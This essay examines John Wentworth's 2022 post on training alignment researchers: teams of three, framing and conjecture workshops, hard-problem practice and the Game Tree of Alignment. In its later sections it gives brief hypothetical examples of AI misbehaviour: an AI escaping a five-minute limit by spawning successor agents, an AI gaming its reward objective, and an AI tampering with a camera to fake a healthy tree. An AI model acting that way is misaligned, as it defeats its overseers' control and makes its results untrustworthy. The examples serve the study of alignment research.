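# John Wentworth's "MATS Models" on training alignment researchers and choosing research problems

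## The 2022 program and what the post set out to do

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published the post *MATS Models* on the forum LessWrong on 9 July 2022. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. In the post, Wentworth describes how he was training the newcomers he mentored that summer, and why he trained them that way. They had come to him through SERI MATS, a program that pairs would-be alignment researchers with established ones. The "models" of the title are his own ideas about how research works, not machine-learning models, and the post covers his methods rather than those of the whole program.

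### Wentworth and his research

Wentworth worked independently, with no employer or supervisor setting his agenda. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 2021 guide for people who wanted to do the same, he recounts quitting his job as a data scientist in late 2018, trying several things over the following year and getting his first research grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate coursework looked a lot like a PhD program. Much of what he brought to the subject came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

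Wentworth studies agency, or what makes it right to describe a physical system as having goals, modelling the world and acting on that model. Theoretical work on such questions is called agent foundations. In May 2022, on the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he explained the puzzle to the host, Daniel Filan, using the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. At its tiny scale, any single measurement of the sugar gradient is extremely noisy, so the cell tracks the concentration over time. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps swimming. If it is falling, the cell stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this in terms of agency, saying that the cell collects information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. But the equations they write down only describe chemical quantities that rise and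 fall, with a few feedback loops, and nobody knows how to derive the cell's goal or world model from them.

Neural networks raise the same difficulty. A network is a vast array of numbers. People talk about it as though it were trying to do things, but there is no accepted way to work out from the numbers what it is supposedly trying to do. This matters for alignment because checking that an AI system's goals match what people want requires knowing what inside the system would count as a goal.

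Wentworth's other starting point was financial markets, where the existing mathematics turned out not to fit. Coherence theorems imply that if nobody can drain money out of a trader through a series of trades, the trader must be acting as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function, a single numerical ranking of outcomes. Financial markets are famously hard to drain of money, so Wentworth looked for the utility function that a market should have according to the theorems. Instead, he found an economic result showing that even an ideal market need not have one.

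Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one stock for the other depends on how they got there, because the path determines how wealth is divided between traders who prefer Apple and traders who prefer Google. A ranking of holdings alone cannot capture that history. The theorems rested on an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on the path. Wentworth concluded that a theory of ideal agents must be checked against real agents, and that the theorems need fixing when the two disagree.

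Abstraction, the other half of his research, is about which parts of the world it makes sense to treat as things. He suspects that the world determines much of this, so that evolution or machine training will push quite different minds towards the same concepts. He has kept to the program since. *The Plan* (2025), an annual statement of what he is working on, still begins with sorting out the confusions about agency and abstraction. He then plans to use the results to read an AI system's internal concepts, and finally to point the system at a good target among them.

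### Why choosing a problem counts as a skill

A field is pre-paradigmatic when the people in it do not yet agree on its basic concepts, its problems or what would count as progress. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* quotes Kuhn's description of optics before Newton, when each writer on light had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. There was no standard set of phenomena that everyone had to explain, so writers were fairly free to choose which experiments to bring in, and in their books they argued with rival schools as much as they investigated nature. Wentworth thought alignment was in the same state: "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems."

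In a settled science, a doctoral student's supervisor hands over a problem that the field already recognises, textbooks supply the methods, and referees can tell whether the result is any good. A newcomer to alignment in 2022 faced several rival research agendas whose proponents disagreed about what the central difficulty was. Choosing badly could waste years, and the newcomer might not notice from the work itself, because code can run and a theorem can be true without having any bearing on whether a powerful AI system does what people want.

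In the 2021 guide, Wentworth tells newcomers to begin with two questions associated with Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems of their field were and, a week or so later, which important problems they were working on. Adapted to alignment, the questions are what the most important problems in the field are and how you are going to solve them. Wentworth thought the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field was having no picture of the main obstacles, or of how their work would remove any of them. In his view, a clear answer to Hamming's questions came close to being enough for a grant, though plenty of people could get one without it.

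Telling people to ask what matters most doesn't make them good at answering. To help with that, the guide recommends reading enough to know which strategies have already failed. It also recommends using knowledge that others in the field lack, because people who look for an untried direction tend to pick the obvious one that everybody has tried. This advice is for someone working alone. *MATS Models*, a year later, is an attempt to turn problem choice and the habits around it into something a group can practise in person.

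If a field has no agreed test of progress, it also has no agreed test of whether a trainee has learned to choose good problems. A mentor can judge by his own view of which problems are good, but that view is also in dispute.

### The summer 2022 program

SERI was the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and MATS then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) announced the summer round as the program's second. It listed Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, Leo Gao, Stuart Armstrong and Wentworth as mentors, each of whom wrote separate selection questions for applicants. The program started on 6 June with four weeks of reading and discussion, about ten hours a week. Next came a two-week "research sprint" in the first half of July to see whether mentor and scholar suited each other, then eight weeks of full-time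 research in Berkeley from 25 July to 16 September. Scholars received $6,000 for finishing the first two stages and $16,000 at the end, with their expenses paid.

Like Wentworth, the organisers called alignment research pre-paradigmatic. They concluded that they should back many different agendas, so that if some failed, the others might still succeed. They saw mentors' time as the scarce resource and let mentors run things largely as they liked. Kidd and colleagues wrote that, for the first few months, they were generally more excited about scholars working on an established mentor's agenda than on their own. But Wentworth used his freedom to spend the early weeks on general research skills and on arguing over which problems deserve attention. His own interests still show in the post's first exercise, which asks participants to write down everything they can think of about the systems that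 selection processes such as evolution produce, a topic close to the centre of his research.

The group had roughly twelve to fifteen people. Wentworth puts the program at three months and his training period at three weeks. Going by the official calendar, he published *MATS Models* at the end of the sprint's first week, a little over two weeks before the Berkeley stage began. He was therefore still using the methods he describes, and his trainees had had almost no time to do their own research.

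MATS has changed a great deal since. It is now an independent charity, its name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and it runs twelve-week fellowships in Berkeley and London. According to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, and they have produced more than 220 research papers. It added its first autumn cohort this year as part of a move to three fellowships a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). Foundational theory of Wentworth's sort is now one of seven tracks, alongside machine-learning experiments, policy, forecasting, computer security, biosecurity and founding new organisations. MATS does list formalising natural abstractions among the research agendas its fellows have helped to develop.

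The shift towards experiments also makes outdated Wentworth's remark in his 2021 guide that alignment was largely a problem that had not happened yet, involving technology nobody had invented. For example, a 2023 paper featured by MATS measured how five existing AI assistants flattered their users at the expense of the truth.

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That is a high figure, but it combines the fellows of every mentor and doesn't account for those who would have entered the field anyway. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of Wentworth's three weeks of exercises in 2022.

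### What the post contains

Wentworth says in the first sentence that he was using the summer to "test out my current best guesses at how to produce strong researchers." "Test" slightly overstates what he did, since he had no comparison group and set no measure of success in advance. The rest of the post mostly describes the guesses and the reasoning behind them.

The post has four parts. In the first, Wentworth argues for teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a person who draws out the others' ideas and writes them up. The second and longest part describes a set of workshops, each meant to build one mental habit. The third covers the Game Tree of Alignment, a group exercise in which people list strategies for alignment, how each would fail, how someone might patch it and how the patch would fail. The fourth is about what there wasn't time to cover in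 three weeks.

One of the workshops in *MATS Models* is an exercise called Framing. Participants are given a concept, such as stable equilibrium, find three examples that don't resemble any they have thought of before, and ask what the concept suggests is interesting about each. Wentworth also uses "frames" loosely, as he did in 2021, to mean ways of looking at a whole field, but participants in this exercise aren't choosing a frame for alignment.

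Wentworth's term "streetlighting" means working on a problem because it is tractable and not because solving it matters most. He uses it in *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay he published on 26 December 2024, which opens with the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The word "streetlight" does not occur in *MATS Models*, but the later essay links back to it, and in both Wentworth worries about people spending years on the wrong problems. In 2022 he was writing about newcomers who had not yet found the important problems, and he thought an exercise could speed them up. By 2024 he was accusing most of an established field of avoiding those problems, and he described his hope that alignment would soon acquire a useful paradigm as "basically dead".

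Wentworth ends the post with what the program left out. He estimated that he would need about a year to train researchers with a range of skills like his own. Some of that time would go to technical study. He guessed that framing exercises could in principle supply 80% of the value of extensive technical knowledge, but only if somebody first went through all the relevant subjects and wrote an exercise for each important idea, which nobody had done. The rest would go to what he calls Hard Problems, which had stumped everyone else. He had spent at least a month on each of several, including the Collatz conjecture, fast matrix multiplication, factoring large integers in polynomial time and beating the financial markets. He insists that trainees aim to solve the problem outright, though he expects them to fail. The attempt should teach them habits such as roughly estimating the result of a long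 calculation before doing it, and finding a way early on to get feedback from the world on whether the work is on track.

Wentworth also admits that he had "no idea how many times or at what intervals" people should repeat the workshops, and that he did not know whether they instilled the skills in any lasting way. One workshop, on designing quick experiments, had depended heavily on his being there to give each group feedback, so another teacher could not yet run it. He had taken the account of how a theorist and a facilitator work together from Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, without asking whether Soares would endorse his version.

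Wentworth's one piece of evidence against all this is that people reported "pretty high value" from doing each workshop once. That is reason enough to try the exercises, but the participants were telling their own mentor, within weeks, that they had found his sessions useful. Nobody could have known in July 2022 whether they would go on to choose better problems.

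## How Wentworth trains researchers: teams of three and practised mental habits

Most of Wentworth's training method follows from asking where a researcher gets enough information to pick out a true or useful theory from the enormous number of possible ones. In *MATS Models* he measures that information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely, which halves the number of theories left to consider.

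### Searching for a theory

Wentworth gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a phenomenon has $2^{40}$ possible explanations, about a trillion, all equally plausible at the start. Each bit of information halves the number left, so it takes 40 bits to get down to one. A yes-or-no experiment yields at most one bit on average, and less if the researcher could have guessed the result. If a yes was 90% likely beforehand, the experiment yields about half a bit on average. Testing the theories one by one yields far less per test, because the answer is almost always no and each no rules out only one theory in a trillion.

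A measurement with 1,000 equally likely results carries about ten bits, so four such measurements could in principle replace 40 yes/no experiments, if the competing theories predict different results. But a researcher who doesn't know which variables matter soon runs out of time. Ten variables that can each take ten values have ten billion combinations. If a theory gives good reason to think that only two of the variables matter, 100 trials cover every combination of those two.

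Wentworth illustrates his case for keeping theory and experiment close together with the history of the transistor. He takes the example from *Shuttling Between Science and Invention*, an essay by Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology. Researchers noticed semiconductors behaving strangely, came up with a theory, and built a device based on it. The device didn't work quite as they had predicted, so they went back to theorising to explain why. The example shows what this loop looks like, but one celebrated success can't establish that discovery usually happens this way.

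For the same reason, Wentworth is impatient with experiments designed to settle one hypothesis, because the information gained would "only be 1 measly bit, at most". He prefers to look at the system in a way that would make the answer obvious and might also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. In machine learning, he suggests looking at the largest singular values of a matrix. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some directions and shrinking others, and its singular values measure how much. If one value is far larger than the rest, almost everything that gets through the matrix depends on a single direction, which is a one-dimensional bottleneck. The singular values would also show whether there were two such directions, or twenty, or a smooth decline with no bottleneck.

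Counting bits works only if the right theory is on the list of candidates. In a pre-paradigmatic field there may be no list, and the researcher may be using the wrong concepts. Wentworth's preference for broad views partly allows for this, since he wants experiments that can show a hypothesis to be "totally confused" as well as true or false. That preference is sensible, but researchers still can't tell from the number of bits in an observation whether it is about the right thing.

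### Why three people, and which three

Wentworth finds that few people are good at both theory and experiment, so he pairs a theorist with an experimentalist. He adds a third person partly because of a view he attributes to Nate Soares, that the hard step in theoretical work is turning a vague intuition into a rigorous proof. On this view, at most two people can do this together, and the second only helps the first get the idea out.

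Programmers sometimes explain faulty code to a rubber duck, because explaining it helps them see the mistake. Unlike the duck, a good facilitator asks for examples, summarises what they have understood so far and restates the argument so that the theorist can correct it. But they never steer the theorist by suggesting solutions, pointing out how the idea might fail or adding ideas of their own. Wentworth thinks vague ideas are brittle, and that a helpful listener can easily replace one with a different idea without either person noticing.

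Under this rule, a facilitator who spots a fatal flaw has to keep quiet about it, so the pair may spend an afternoon making a bad argument precise. Asking for a concrete example will often expose the flaw anyway.

The name "distillitator" came from Eli Tyre, who used it for someone who both writes up other people's ideas and facilitates double crux. In double crux, two people who disagree look for an underlying belief that, if changed, would change their minds about the disagreement. Wentworth argues that writing up ideas and facilitating use the same skill of building a mental picture of what someone else means and keeping it consistent with theirs. The examples and restatements that help a facilitator understand a theorist will also help a reader.

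The distillitator is the third member of the team, and Wentworth also has a separate argument for teams of three. He thinks three is the most people who can actively work on the same thing in the same place at once. With more, either they split the work into chunks or somebody ends up watching. A team of four can work but is usually no better than a team of three, and a team of five is usually worse because subgroups form.

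Each person must make sure that the work in their role gets done, but they needn't do it themselves. Wentworth encourages experimentalists to work through the mathematics and theorists to write code, so that all three team members understand each other's work. He expects experimentalists to be the easiest to recruit, because experience in machine learning shows on a CV. Writing samples help to identify a distillitator. Theorists are the hardest to spot, since many of them explain their ideas badly.

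Psychologists have tested the claim about team size on puzzles. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues had people work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial, participants proposed an equation in letters, got the answer in letters, guessed at part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than pairs, and fewer than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), Wiley and Jensen found that groups of three had a similar advantage over pairs and individuals on arithmetic puzzles of this kind.

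The letters task is a small version of Wentworth's search problem. Ten letters can stand for ten numbers in about 3.6 million ways, so a solver needs roughly 22 bits of information to find the right one. The larger groups proposed more complex equations, which can give more information per trial. That fits his advice well. But the groups of five did no worse than the groups of three, so the study doesn't support his claim that five is too many. It also didn't test specialised roles, and its puzzle had a definite answer that participants could check within the session, unlike research that lasts months and has no agreed answer. Laughlin's team called for tests on other kinds of problem, according to the British Psychological Society's magazine The Psychologist.

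### From a party to a conjecture

Wentworth's conjecture workshop gives the theorist and the facilitator practice in their roles. The theorist starts with an intuitive argument and tries to turn it into a mathematical statement, while the facilitator draws it out of them. Wentworth works through an example about planning a party.

The first step is a concrete story. The host wants ten people in one room on one night. If each person could do, say, 100 different things that night, the evening could go $100^{10}$ ways, and the host wants one of them. Whenever the speaker says something vague, the facilitator asks what it corresponds to physically.

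The next step is to make a concrete claim, in this case that the host has to send everyone an invitation with the same time and place. If half the guests get a different invitation, the party fails, so the host's actions need to agree with each other and with the goal.

The speaker then generalises that a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction" to steer part of the world into a small set of possible states. The facilitator has the speaker repeat this claim slowly, several times. Each time an important thing comes up, they name it and ask what kind of thing it is. For example, they ask whether a "direction" is a number, a list of numbers, or a probability distribution.

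The fourth step is a formal statement. Wentworth's draft is that many of the host's actions must choose an outcome in the top few percent as measured by

$$E[\log P'[X]]$$

Here $X$ is a state of the world, and $P'$ is a probability distribution over states in which the party succeeds. A state scores highly if it is likely under $P'$, and $E$ is the average over what might happen. An action therefore "points in the right direction" if it leads to an unusually high expected score. The facilitator asks whether the story can vary in ways that the formula can't, or the other way round. If anything is still vague, the pair go back to the story.

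The last step is what Wentworth calls wiggling. In school geometry, it helps to picture a diagram moving, to see which parts can shift and which the conditions hold fixed. The pair do the same with the formal statement and their example. Wentworth doesn't apply this step to the party, but if it moved from Friday to Saturday, the host would still succeed as long as every invitation changed too. The date can therefore vary, but it must be the same on every invitation.

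Suppose that $P'$ counts a party on either night as a success, and that the host scores each invitation separately, before settling the others. Friday and Saturday invitations then get the same score, so five of each would pass the test and still ruin the party. The statement needs to cover the invitations taken together, which was the point of the original story but got lost in the draft. The last step is meant to catch this kind of loss. Wentworth says that the steps probably aren't close to the best possible and tells people to experiment with them.

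### Framing and the other exercises

Stable equilibrium, the sample concept in the framing exercise, is a state that a system returns to after a small push. The usual example is a ball at the bottom of a bowl. The exercise calls for less familiar examples, such as, perhaps, two supermarket queues that stay about the same length because shoppers join the shorter one. A researcher who sees the queues as an equilibrium can ask what restores the balance and how large a disturbance it can absorb. The queues would stop evening out, for instance, if shoppers couldn't see the other queue.

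Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to using mathematics in real life is noticing where it applies, and that this exercise should help because it gives people practice at noticing. He also argues that odd examples force people to decide which parts of a concept are essential. The exercise gets harder as people improve, because someone who has already seen many information channels has to find a stranger one. Other concepts on his list include addition, competition and agents.

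An opening exercise in writing down ideas supplies material for the remaining workshops, most of which train people to keep something extra in mind while they work.

| Exercise | What people do | What they practise tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Examples | Read the abstract of an unfamiliar paper and sketch an example after each sentence, while a partner complains that it is too vague | A concrete case of whatever is under discussion |
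| Existing Evidence | Take a claim and ask what everyday experience would look like if it were true | What the claim implies about the world |
| Runtime Fermi Estimates | Guess how long each part of a program will take, then run it | The rough cost of each step |
| Great Papers | Take notes on how Shannon, Turing or Einstein wrote a famous paper, leaving aside its content | What the writing does for a reader |
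| Concrete-Before-Abstract | Edit a draft so that an example comes before each abstract idea | Whether the reader has something to picture |
| Hook Workshop | Write several openings for a piece and swap them with a partner | Whether a reader can see what it is about and why it is interesting |

The runtime exercise gives the quickest feedback. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Wentworth tells people to assume a billion cycles per second, so the estimate is about a second, which anyone can check by running the program.

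Wentworth explains the shared skill in a companion post, *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*. He hypothesizes that much of expertise consists of keeping track of something that isn't directly visible, such as an opponent's likely cards in poker or a reader's growing confusion. His main example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who listened to mathematicians describe a theorem while picturing an object that met each of their conditions. By the end he might have a hairy green ball in mind, and if the theorem wasn't true of the ball, he said "False!" A student watching would have seen Feynman catch the error without learning how. Asking him how he did it might not have helped, since he may have assumed that everyone pictured examples. So Wentworth advises students to ask a mentor, "What are you tracking in your head?"

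Wentworth says he won't defend the hypothesis much, and his evidence is his own experience. He also expects the skill to help people with spare mental capacity most, because someone who can barely follow a proof can't track anything else while doing so. If he's right, exercises that suit a selected group of aspiring researchers might not help a typical class much.

Wentworth says that putting the concrete before the abstract is probably the most valuable writing tool he uses, and that it suits how people think. One well-known experiment points the other way. Researchers led by Jennifer Kaminski taught college students a mathematical concept, some through real-world examples and others through abstract symbols. Those who learned from examples couldn't apply the concept to new situations, while those who started with symbols were much more likely to do so, according to Ohio State University's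 *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008). The Psychologist reported that students taught with a mixture of the two also did worse than those taught only with symbols. That comparison is closer to Wentworth's advice, since he wants the abstract idea to follow the example.

The finding has not held up as a general rule. *The Disappearing “Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”* (2020) describes a replication in which minor changes to the teaching materials cast doubt on it. Concreteness fading is a teaching method that starts with a concrete case and removes detail until only the symbols are left. It resembles Wentworth's conjecture workshop more than his editing rule.

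Kaminski's experiment was about learning mathematics, so it doesn't show that essays should open with definitions. It bears more directly on the framing exercise, which is meant to help people recognise a concept in new places. Kaminski's team suspected that a concrete example links knowledge to the situation where people learned it. Wentworth asks for several examples that look nothing like each other, which might weaken that link, but none of these studies tested his version.

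### A month on an impossible problem

The year of training that Wentworth thought necessary would include long attempts at famous unsolved problems as well as technical study. He wants trainees to experience problems where the standard undergraduate tools aren't enough and random attempts get nowhere, and to get used to tackling problems that nobody would consider them qualified to solve. When something seems intuitively true, he wants them to trace where the intuition comes from and build a proof from that, rather than just manipulating symbols.

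Most of the problems on his 2022 list look different now. One was to multiply two n-by-n matrices in close to $n^2$ steps. The ordinary method takes about $n^3$, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument. For matrices with a million rows, $n^{9/4}$ is about 32 times $n^2$, and the ratio grows with n. If OpenAI's lower bound is right, the near-$n^2$ method that Wentworth spent at least a month looking for doesn't exist.

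Another was solving 3SAT efficiently. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets them all. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps for n variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, overturning a widely used assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

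OpenAI proved a similar result at about the same time, but its algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to trying every setting on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. "Efficiently" normally means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Whether 3SAT can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that it can't. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that since the late 1970s researchers have regarded this result as a warm-up for proving the conjecture itself.

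There is also no publicly known way to factor large integers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, though the best proven methods improved a great deal this autumn. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) adapted the new 3SAT technique to factoring. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Cogentic system proved a stronger bound in November, though it still falls short of polynomial time.

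The Collatz conjecture is also still open. You start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that you always reach 1, as in 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A proof from September 2026, listed by the formal-mathematics site ProofAtlas, shows only that a fixed share of starting numbers get there quickly.

The exercise still works, since Wentworth expected people to fail. A solved problem may even make better practice, because a trainee can spend a month on it and then compare their ideas with a real solution, provided people can learn from that solution. Rousseau pointed out in late October that nobody had yet written a human-readable explanation of the 3SAT results, and Anthropic's formal proof runs to about 152,000 lines. The faster matrix multiplication method is more promising, since Shpilka (2026) explains it for other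 researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

A bigger limitation, present from the start, is that each mathematical problem on the list has an exact statement and a clear test of success, while alignment has neither. A month on Collatz might therefore make someone a more persistent and inventive problem-solver without making them any better at choosing which problem to work on.

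## Wentworth's case for starting from the bottlenecks

Wentworth wants newcomers to look for the obstacles that many alignment strategies share before committing to one strategy. He argues in *MATS Models* that most newcomers otherwise waste years on low-value subproblems or on approaches that lead nowhere.

### The same few first ideas

In September 2022, as the summer program was ending, Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as by interpreting another AI's internals or looking for flaws in its plans. He also thought most newcomers took about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work, and he called those years the Path of Alignment Maturity. Both figures are one mentor's impressions, and he admitted he had very little data for the second.

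In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth uses a comedy sketch to explain his objection to the popular idea of handing alignment over to an AI. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. A cleverer expert would hardly help, because the client doesn't understand the request. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment over to an AI will be in the client's position, so how much they can usefully hand over depends mostly on how well they understand the problem themselves.

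People with a background in theory tend to start with a different idea, which is to find the part of the world that behaves like an agent, infer its goal and have the AI pursue that goal. Wentworth started there too, in about 2016. He later tried a toy version on equations describing how *E. coli* swims towards sugar, looking for a simple model of the world embedded in them. The results were wildly unstable because the equations didn't constrain the answer nearly enough. He concluded that he had left out the requirement that an agent's model contain variables corresponding to things around it, such as the sugar.

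In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (December 2022), Wentworth suggests that most people struggle to drop a first idea because they think it is the only good one they have. In high school he believed he had found a fast way to factor large integers. He noticed that one step didn't work, told himself the step was unimportant, and took months to give up. Shortly after college he lost a couple of thousand dollars trading currencies based on another big idea. He advises against fighting the attachment directly, since most people can't control their emotions that well. He recommends finding more ideas instead, so that losing one matters less.

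### Playing out the game tree

In the Game Tree of Alignment, a group lists strategies, the ways they could fail, and patches for those failures, so people come up with plenty of ideas and have to attack every one. If a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, they argue over the evidence for that assumption. Wentworth expects the tree to quickly get too big to handle, and when it does, they look for problems that have come up in several places and merge them.

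One branch of *Alignment Game Tree*, a document that participants wrote together, starts with a proposal to limit the damage an AI can do by giving it only five minutes and few resources. The objection is that the AI could start a second five-minute agent, which starts a third, or start an agent with no limit. So the participants proposed banning the AI from creating successors. But then someone has to define "successor" precisely, and it isn't obvious whether the term covers, say, a script left running or a person the AI has persuaded to carry on.

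Another patch is to make the AI value finishing the task on its own within five minutes, so that using other agents scores worse. After four moves, the discussion had shifted from a timer to what the AI wants. Someone would then have to define what it means for an AI to care about finishing the task this way, and the participants suspected that this would be just as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

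Other branches reach similar places. The last row below comes from a separate tree, *Technical alignment game tree draft*.

| Strategy | How it fails | Patch | How the patch fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define agency mathematically, then recognise an AI's goals | The goals may make no sense to humans | None listed | |
| Grow a part of the AI that holds human values | Nobody can tell whether it has formed | Copy human values from a language model | That part may lose out to the others |
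| Have each generation of AI supervise a slightly smarter one | Values drift too slowly for anyone to notice | Hope that agents resist drifting | Nobody knows whether they would |
| Train the AI with rewards | It learns to game the objective | Keep improving the objective | Spotting the gaming requires seeing inside the AI, which gets harder as it improves |

Most of these branches fail because nobody can look at an AI and tell what its goals are. That is a good candidate for a bottleneck, a subproblem that blocks many strategies until someone solves it. But several of the failures are also about whether good behaviour survives as the AI becomes more capable, and someone else might have called that the bottleneck. The exercise produces a list of failures, and people still have to judge which ones are the same problem.

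In the summer of 2022, about 15 people wrote a single tree as a giant nested list in a shared document. Wentworth found it "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He thought it might help to give some people the sole job of attacking proposals, or to put the tree on sticky notes on a wall.

Three participants, Garrett, Chu and Johannes, had a more serious complaint. They wrote in *How (not) to choose a research project* that the tree gave them little insight into what to work on. Most criticisms applied only to one proposal, and people spent their time arguing about whether a problem affected it. So the three left out proposals. Each wrote "Alignment" at the top of a page, drew arrows down to the problems that make it hard, and then from those to the problems underneath. They merged their trees and looked for what the problems had in common.

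They found that nobody had precisely defined concepts such as agency, optimisation and value, and they planned a general method for defining them. Wentworth told them it was the best project he had heard so far. They soon decided it was a bad project, noting that it had been among the first he looked at and that the others were worse. They also concluded that beginners can't identify the single most important problem before doing some research. They recommended collecting several very important problems and working on whichever one they had a clever idea for.

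Wentworth ran the exercise differently the following winter. Rohan's *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes groups of two or three, in which one person listed proposals and the others tried to break them. Four weeks later the trainees did a second round and asked which failures kept coming up. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints". A constraint is taut if loosening it would improve the result. If a bakery has spare flour but its only oven is always full, the oven is the taut constraint. In *constraints and slackness reasoning exercises*, people practise by reading the rules of made-up games and predicting which constraint will hold players back most.

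The second round concentrates on the step that Garrett and colleagues had found missing. It also introduces a bias, because Wentworth asked the trainees to prepare by looking through lists of known barriers, including his own posts on why popular proposals fail. Trainees who then found the bottlenecks he expected might have been remembering them. But people struggle without preparation. Rohan found that working quickly required knowing the main proposals and their weaknesses by heart, and Sophia, who organised a local session, warned that the exercise might not work as well for people without a basic understanding of AI safety.

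### The bottleneck Wentworth found

Wentworth considers the outstanding bottleneck to be ontology identification, the problem of finding which structures inside an AI's model of the world correspond to human concepts. For example, he wants a tree he has planted to actually be healthy, not just to think that it is.

Suppose an AI looks after the tree, and its owner rewards it whenever the tree looks good on camera. The AI might learn to aim for a healthy tree or for a healthy-looking picture, and both would earn the same rewards at first. But once the AI can paint the leaves or tamper with the camera, it can produce a healthy-looking picture without keeping the tree healthy. To aim the AI at the tree's health, someone has to find what corresponds to health in the AI's model. It may be spread across thousands of numbers, or the AI may divide up the world in a way that has no single quantity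 for health.

More computing power wouldn't solve this by itself. In another winter exercise, trainees imagined a computer that could finish any program within microseconds. One option was to write a program that takes a neural network and returns the structures that represent human concepts. Trainees could leave blanks for functions they didn't know how to write, since the purpose was to find where they got stuck. Rohan had no concrete idea how to start.

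Wentworth argues that the same gap blocks different research programs. Researchers trying to interpret a neural network often assume that its basic unit is the neuron, or another easily measured structure, and then find that each one represents several unrelated things. He faults them for picking a unit instead of discovering which units the network uses. A theorist trying to define something that copies itself, such as a bacterium, has to say what counts as a copy when no two bacteria are identical atom for atom. Wentworth also thinks that 60–80% of philosophy consists of working out precisely what people mean by their concepts.

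Wentworth's best argument for starting from bottlenecks is that the work should still be useful after a few surprises. Nobody knows which path alignment will take, but a subproblem that blocks many of the paths people have thought of is more likely to block the ones they haven't, including the one alignment ends up taking. He compares the situation to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. An engineer who didn't know which design would win could still have benefited from making prototypes quickly and finding ways to see the electric fields inside them.

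The argument works best when the strategies on the list are varied. If three quarters of newcomers from machine learning start with the same idea, a tree they write together may have dozens of branches that are versions of one strategy. A problem that recurs in all of them might result more from the newcomers' shared idea than from the nature of alignment.

### Three researchers, one problem

In 2022 Wentworth offered some evidence that the bottleneck was more than his own preoccupation. He claimed that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all ended up on essentially the same subproblem "by very different paths". Christiano had come from training AI systems with human feedback, Garrabrant from the mathematics of agents, and Wentworth from biology and markets.

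He adds that Christiano got there within months of adopting a method called builder/breaker, after years on other approaches. The builder proposes a strategy and argues that it is safe under stated assumptions. The breaker looks for a case that fits those assumptions but ends badly, and the builder then adds detail or further assumptions to rule that case out. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends counterexamples that defeat as many similar proposals as possible. Christiano works on worst cases partly because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice. The method closely resembles the game tree, so Wentworth expected the exercise to speed people up.

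The weight of the agreement depends on how independently the three researchers chose their problems. Suppose, for illustration, that there were ten equally attractive problems. If all three chose separately, they would agree by chance 1% of the time. If two of them each had an even chance of adopting the first one's problem, and otherwise chose separately, all three would agree about 30% of the time. The real figure is unknown, but the three worked in a small field and read each other's posts.

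Wentworth also chose the three examples knowing what they worked on, and he doesn't count the researchers who settled on something else. The judgment that the three problems are the same is his own, and Christiano's version was about getting an AI to report what it knows, while Wentworth asks which concepts the world itself favours. The evidence for the speed of builder/breaker is one person's history, and Christiano's earlier years may have prepared him to use the method well. Wentworth calls that earlier work a dead end, but he only predicted that Christiano would eventually agree.

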